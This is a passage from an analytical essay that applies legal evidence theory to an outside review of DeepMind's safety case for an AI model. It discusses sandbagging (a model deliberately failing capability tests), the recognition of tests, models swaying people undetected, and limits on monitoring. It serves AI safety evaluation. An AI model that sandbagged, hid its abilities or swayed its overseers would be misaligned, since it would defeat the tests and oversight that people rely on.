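| It does not reliably show top human-level stealth on DeepMind's tasks | Moderate |
| It lacks the stealth that would matter in deployment | Weak |
| It does not reliably show the aware behaviour that the tests measure | Moderate |
| It lacks the situational awareness that would matter in deployment | Weak |

Nine of the eleven tests of situational awareness were variants of the configuration-file task, so the reviewers counted all eleven as about three distinct tests. Only two of the five stealth tests gave much support. For example, a model might fail a long strategic task because it plans badly rather than because it is bad at hiding. Most of the awareness tests also took place in a single session, whereas a deployed system may build up knowledge over many sessions or find it in its instructions.

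The reviewers didn't publish numbers because the likelihoods would have been highly subjective, the tests overlapped, and the main dispute was whether the tests measured the right thing. Ronald Meester raised similar objections to Bayesian networks of whole criminal cases. The two people who weighed the evidence valued the exercise but not its results. The verbal ratings avoid false precision, but a reader can't tell whether "moderate" means the results were three times or thirty times as probable if the claim was true as if it was false.

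The reviewers also wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that a safety case fails to justify its conclusion:

- The test results can't support the claim. They overlap, leave out much of what a deployed system could use, and don't rule out that the model failed on purpose.
- Human oversight may be weaker than DeepMind assumed. AI systems can produce more work than people can check, and many copies of one model can make the same mistake. In DeepMind's own tests, models swayed people's decisions 35–56% of the time without detection.
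- Tests of a model are not enough without evidence about the company. The developer should also show how it controls changes to the model, protects the tests from tampering and resists commercial pressure to relax its safeguards.

### Failing a test on purpose

A model that lacks situational awareness will fail DeepMind's tests, but so will a model that has it and does not act on it. Researchers use "sandbagging" to mean deliberately underperforming on a test. If both kinds of model always fail, the likelihood ratio between inability and sandbagging is 1, and the result does not help a reviewer choose between them, just as the particle in Barry George's pocket did not help show whether he had fired the gun.

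DeepMind's claim was broader, however, because a model with the ability might also try its best and pass. The strength of a failed test as evidence of inability therefore depends on how many capable models would sandbag. If h is that share, q is the probability that a capable model fails a test when it tries, and n is the number of independent tests, then a model that fails them all gives:

likelihood ratio = 1 / (h + (1 − h) × qⁿ)

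The table assumes that a capable model that tries will fail one test in ten.

| Share of capable models that would sandbag | Likelihood ratio after one failed test | After three failed tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 1,000 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 91 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.9 |
| 25% | 3.1 | 4.0 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 |

If 10% of capable models would sandbag, even a hundred failed tests could not raise the likelihood ratio above 10. Tribe found a similar limit when he added the possibility of a frame-up to the palm-print case.

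The difficulty is greatest when the tests measure situational awareness. To sandbag, a model has to recognise that it is taking a test, which is a kind of situational awareness. The models that could distort the results are therefore the ones the developer most needs to find. By contrast, a developer with separate evidence that a model can't recognise tests could trust its poor results on a hacking test more.

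Evidence helps more if the two explanations predict different results. A developer could try to bring out hidden abilities, for instance by training the model further on the same tasks. If the model's scores stayed low, inability would become the better explanation. Researchers could also examine the model's internal workings. The reviewers complain that DeepMind's tests of situational awareness did neither.

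Evidence about how the developer built the model may help too. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, criticise safety cases for advanced AI for mostly justifying a finished model at deployment. In older industries, a safety case begins with development and continues until the system goes out of use. Aircraft are safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout their design, not only because test flights succeeded. For an AI model, the developer might show that its training gave little reward for deception. That could justify a lower estimate of the share of models that would sandbag, whereas more tests of the same kind could not.

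### Inability or concealment

Under Allen and Pardo's theory, the reviewers would compare inability and sandbagging as explanations of the failed tests. Both explain the failures equally well, but sandbagging needs more assumptions, because the model would have to recognise the tests, have some reason to fail them, and fail consistently. Under the theory's rule for civil cases, the developer would probably win.

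The criminal rule fits better, because the developer's burden is more like a prosecutor's. Under that rule, the safety argument would succeed only if there were a plausible account of why the system is safe and no plausible account in which it is dangerous. Sandbagging would therefore defeat the argument if it were a plausible explanation, even if it were not the better one.

A probabilist would question whether simplicity is a good guide here. Weak models can't recognise tests, so for them the simple explanation is nearly always right. As models become more capable, sandbagging becomes more probable, but the failed tests look the same. A reviewer who relies on simplicity might therefore keep choosing the simpler explanation after it has become the wrong one. A probabilist could raise the estimated share of sandbaggers with each new model, although it would be hard to say by how much.

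Part of DeepMind's argument also lacked what Wagenaar, van Koppen and Crombag called an anchor. DeepMind claimed that humans under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm, and said its evidence was threat modelling and examples. The reviewers found only a short paragraph comparing AI systems with human employees. That comparison makes the argument more coherent but doesn't show that the claim is true.

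### Objections that offer no rival account

Sandbagging is a rival explanation of the test results. Many defeaters are not, as some of the reviewers' objections show.

| Objection to DeepMind's argument | Does it describe another way things could be? |
|---|---|
| The model may have failed the tests on purpose | Yes |
| An engineer may give an AI coding tool too much access | Yes |
| Nine of the eleven awareness tests check for much the same thing | No |
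| DeepMind doesn't specify how people will oversee the model | No |

The last two objections leave the claim without enough support, but neither includes an account of how the model would cause harm. A reviewer who only compared accounts would have no rival to DeepMind's and would accept it by default. That would be wrong, just as it would be wrong to approve the drug pump after learning that the scale used in its tests was faulty.

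Looking for defeaters is therefore closer to the rule that evidence must exclude every reasonable hypothesis of innocence, especially in its Canadian form, under which a gap in the prosecution's evidence can be enough for a reasonable doubt. A reviewer likewise doesn't have to prove that the model is dangerous. The reviewers say their counter-cases do not attempt to show that severe harm will occur.

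Allen and Pardo's criminal rule could give the same result, because an account of safety that rests on weak tests may not be plausible. But the objection would then succeed without anyone comparing accounts.

Both methods need a limit on which doubts count, because a determined critic can always think of another. Canadian judges distinguish plausible theories from speculation, and Assurance 2.0 counts only credible doubts. Neither distinction is precise. DeepMind had listed several defeaters, or doubts about its own safety case, including that its tests might be too specific and that it had compared the model with very few people. It still expected the safety case to hold in the near future. The reviewers replied that DeepMind had neither estimated these risks nor explained why they were acceptable.

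Small doubts can also add up, like the five explanations that together left a one in seven chance that Dana was innocent. A company that uses Assurance 2.0 has to consider the combined risk from its residual doubts. Even if it does so in words, it is roughly estimating the total.

### Missing base rates and unknown dangers

If a model sandbags successfully, nobody finds out, so nobody can count how often capable models do it. Developers might use earlier models as a reference class, but these could be a poor guide to a new one. DeepMind expected its safety case to cover the model's immediate successors for about four months. The reviewers objected that the argument relies on models lacking certain abilities, some of which developers are meanwhile trying to improve. Situational awareness, for example, makes a system more useful because the system can do more without help.

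A probabilist can use a range of estimates for the share of sandbaggers. After three failed tests, the likelihood ratio in the table falls from 91 to 4 as that share rises from 1% to 25%. Starting from even odds, the probability of inability falls from 0.99 to 0.80. With a range this wide, the decision depends on the share of sandbaggers, which the tests didn't measure. Someone who compares explanations doesn't have to state the share but still has to decide how plausible sandbagging is, which requires much the same background knowledge.

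If the developer must exclude every reasonable danger, the exact share matters less, because any reasonable possibility of sandbagging blocks the argument. This standard is cautious, but it could defeat every inability argument that relies on tests alone, even when the model is harmless.

There may also be dangers that nobody has thought of. The reviewers found several ways a model could cause severe harm without much stealth or situational awareness. One would require only that the model can write and modify code. In this example, an engineer lets an AI coding tool change the settings of an important online service. The change passes the automatic checks, a colleague approves it, and a later shift in demand causes a widespread outage.

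Jellema's point about explanations that nobody has proposed also applies to DeepMind's list of dangers. If a small part-time team could add to the list, it was probably incomplete, and a larger team might have found more.

Barrett and colleagues met a version of this problem in their 2025 study. Monitoring for new kinds of attack was supposed to deal with dangers nobody could foresee. But the monitoring might fail, and Assurance 2.0 requires the developer to assess the risk from that residual doubt, which would mean estimating the likelihood and severity of attacks nobody has imagined. Barrett and colleagues suggest putting more emphasis on resilience, meaning the ability to limit damage and recover from it.

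Neither probabilities nor comparisons of explanations help much with dangers that nobody has described, but reviewers can at least ask how thoroughly and independently people have searched for them.

### Review without an opposing party

Each side in a trial has a strong reason to attack the other's explanations. A developer writes its own safety case, and often nobody has the job of opposing it. If reviewers compared only the accounts they were given, the developer's might be the only one.

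An outside reviewer can partly fill this role. The team that examined DeepMind's argument tried to show that the system was not safe to deploy, to counter the authors' confirmation bias. The team considers the closest work to its own to be the reviews of the AI company Anthropic's risk reports by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR had more contact with Anthropic than the team had with DeepMind.

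But an outside reviewer usually can't demand documents or question witnesses. The DeepMind team had no description of the whole system or of who would use it, so it spent time constructing its own. The team recommends that developers let trusted reviewers run tests, read logs and watch how the safeguards work in practice.

A reviewer who sets out to find fault can also go too far. The reviewers cited two accidents to challenge DeepMind's assumption that severe harm requires great stealth. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million computers, with estimated losses of around $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In 2012, a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital cost more than $460 million. But the reviewers had defined severe harm as losses above $1 billion, or at least a hundred deaths or thousands of casualties. A lawyer for the other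 side would probably have pointed out that, by the reviewers' own figures, the Knight Capital loss does not meet that definition.

Some researchers have proposed that reviewers examine the safety case alongside a risk case, which argues that the system is dangerous. Feakins and colleagues object that the British Ministry of Defence considered and rejected risk cases, and that their inventors meant them to replace safety cases. These objections apply less to counter-cases, which attack the developer's argument without having to prove that the system is dangerous.

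A counter-case may also make the objections more persuasive. In Pennington and Hastie's 1988 experiment, students favoured a side more when its evidence was presented in story order. A safety case presents the developer's evidence as an organised argument, while objections may reach the decision-maker as a list. If executives and regulators react as those students did, organising the objections into a counter-case would make the comparison fairer.

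In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) warn that AI tools can now write safety documents that look coherent even if nobody involved properly understands the system. They propose that whoever decides on deployment should state in writing what they understand and what they don't, and show that they can explain the safety argument, reason with it, predict from it, challenge it and revise it. The proposal includes tests of these abilities, but the researchers have not yet tried them out.

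### What numbers can add

Numbers are most clearly useful for comparing risks. Feakins and colleagues mention work by OpenAI and Apollo Research on a training technique that reduced scheming from over 10% to under 1%. Describing both rates as "low" would hide a tenfold improvement. But the figures come from tests, so if the technique also made models better at recognising tests, some of the improvement might not carry over to ordinary use.

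Comparisons can also help a developer decide which doubts, or defeaters, to investigate first. Barrett and colleagues recommend considering how much a defeater would reduce confidence, how likely it is to be right, and how much work it would take to resolve. If one defeater has a 50% chance of lowering confidence by ten points and another has a 10% chance of lowering it by twenty, the expected losses are five points and two points. If both would take a week to resolve, the developer should start with the first. Rough estimates are enough, because the developer only needs to rank the defeaters.

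A threshold can show that an argument is too weak, even if nobody can calculate the exact risk. In Buhl and colleagues' illustration, the yearly probability of an event that kills at least 1,000 people had to be below one in ten million. Suppose reviewers think this probability would be one in a thousand if the safety argument were wrong. The developer would then need more than 99.99% confidence in the argument, even if the system posed no risk when the argument was right. The 95% confidence that was already so hard to reach for the cyber-misuse plan would be far too low.

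Engineers often measure a risk by multiplying the probability of a harm by its severity. Feakins and colleagues point out that if human extinction is treated as infinitely severe, the risk is infinite whether its probability is one in ten or one in a billion. British safety law avoids this problem by requiring companies to make risks as low as reasonably practicable, so they can stop when further improvement would cost grossly more than it was worth. The probabilities still matter, though, since almost anyone would choose a system with a one in a billion chance of causing extinction over one with a one in ten chance.

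Numbers also let people check whether their confidence is justified. In an example from Barrett and colleagues, a weather forecaster predicts that tomorrow will be sunny all day. If her forecasts of sunshine have been wrong one time in twenty, and her past record is a good guide, she can be 95% confident in this one. An AI developer could check parts of a safety case in a similar way. If it is 95% confident that its monitoring will detect a simulated attack within a day, it can stage 200 such attacks and expect to detect about 190. If it detects only 150, it was overconfident. People could check a rating of "moderate" in this way only after agreeing what it meant.

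A good record on simulated attacks is weaker evidence about real attacks, because the people who stage the simulations can only use kinds of attack they have thought of. Developers also can't build up a record for claims about catastrophes. If a company deployed a hundred systems without a disaster, each could still have carried a risk of one in a thousand. If each system ran for a year, that risk would be ten thousand times the limit in Buhl and colleagues' illustration.
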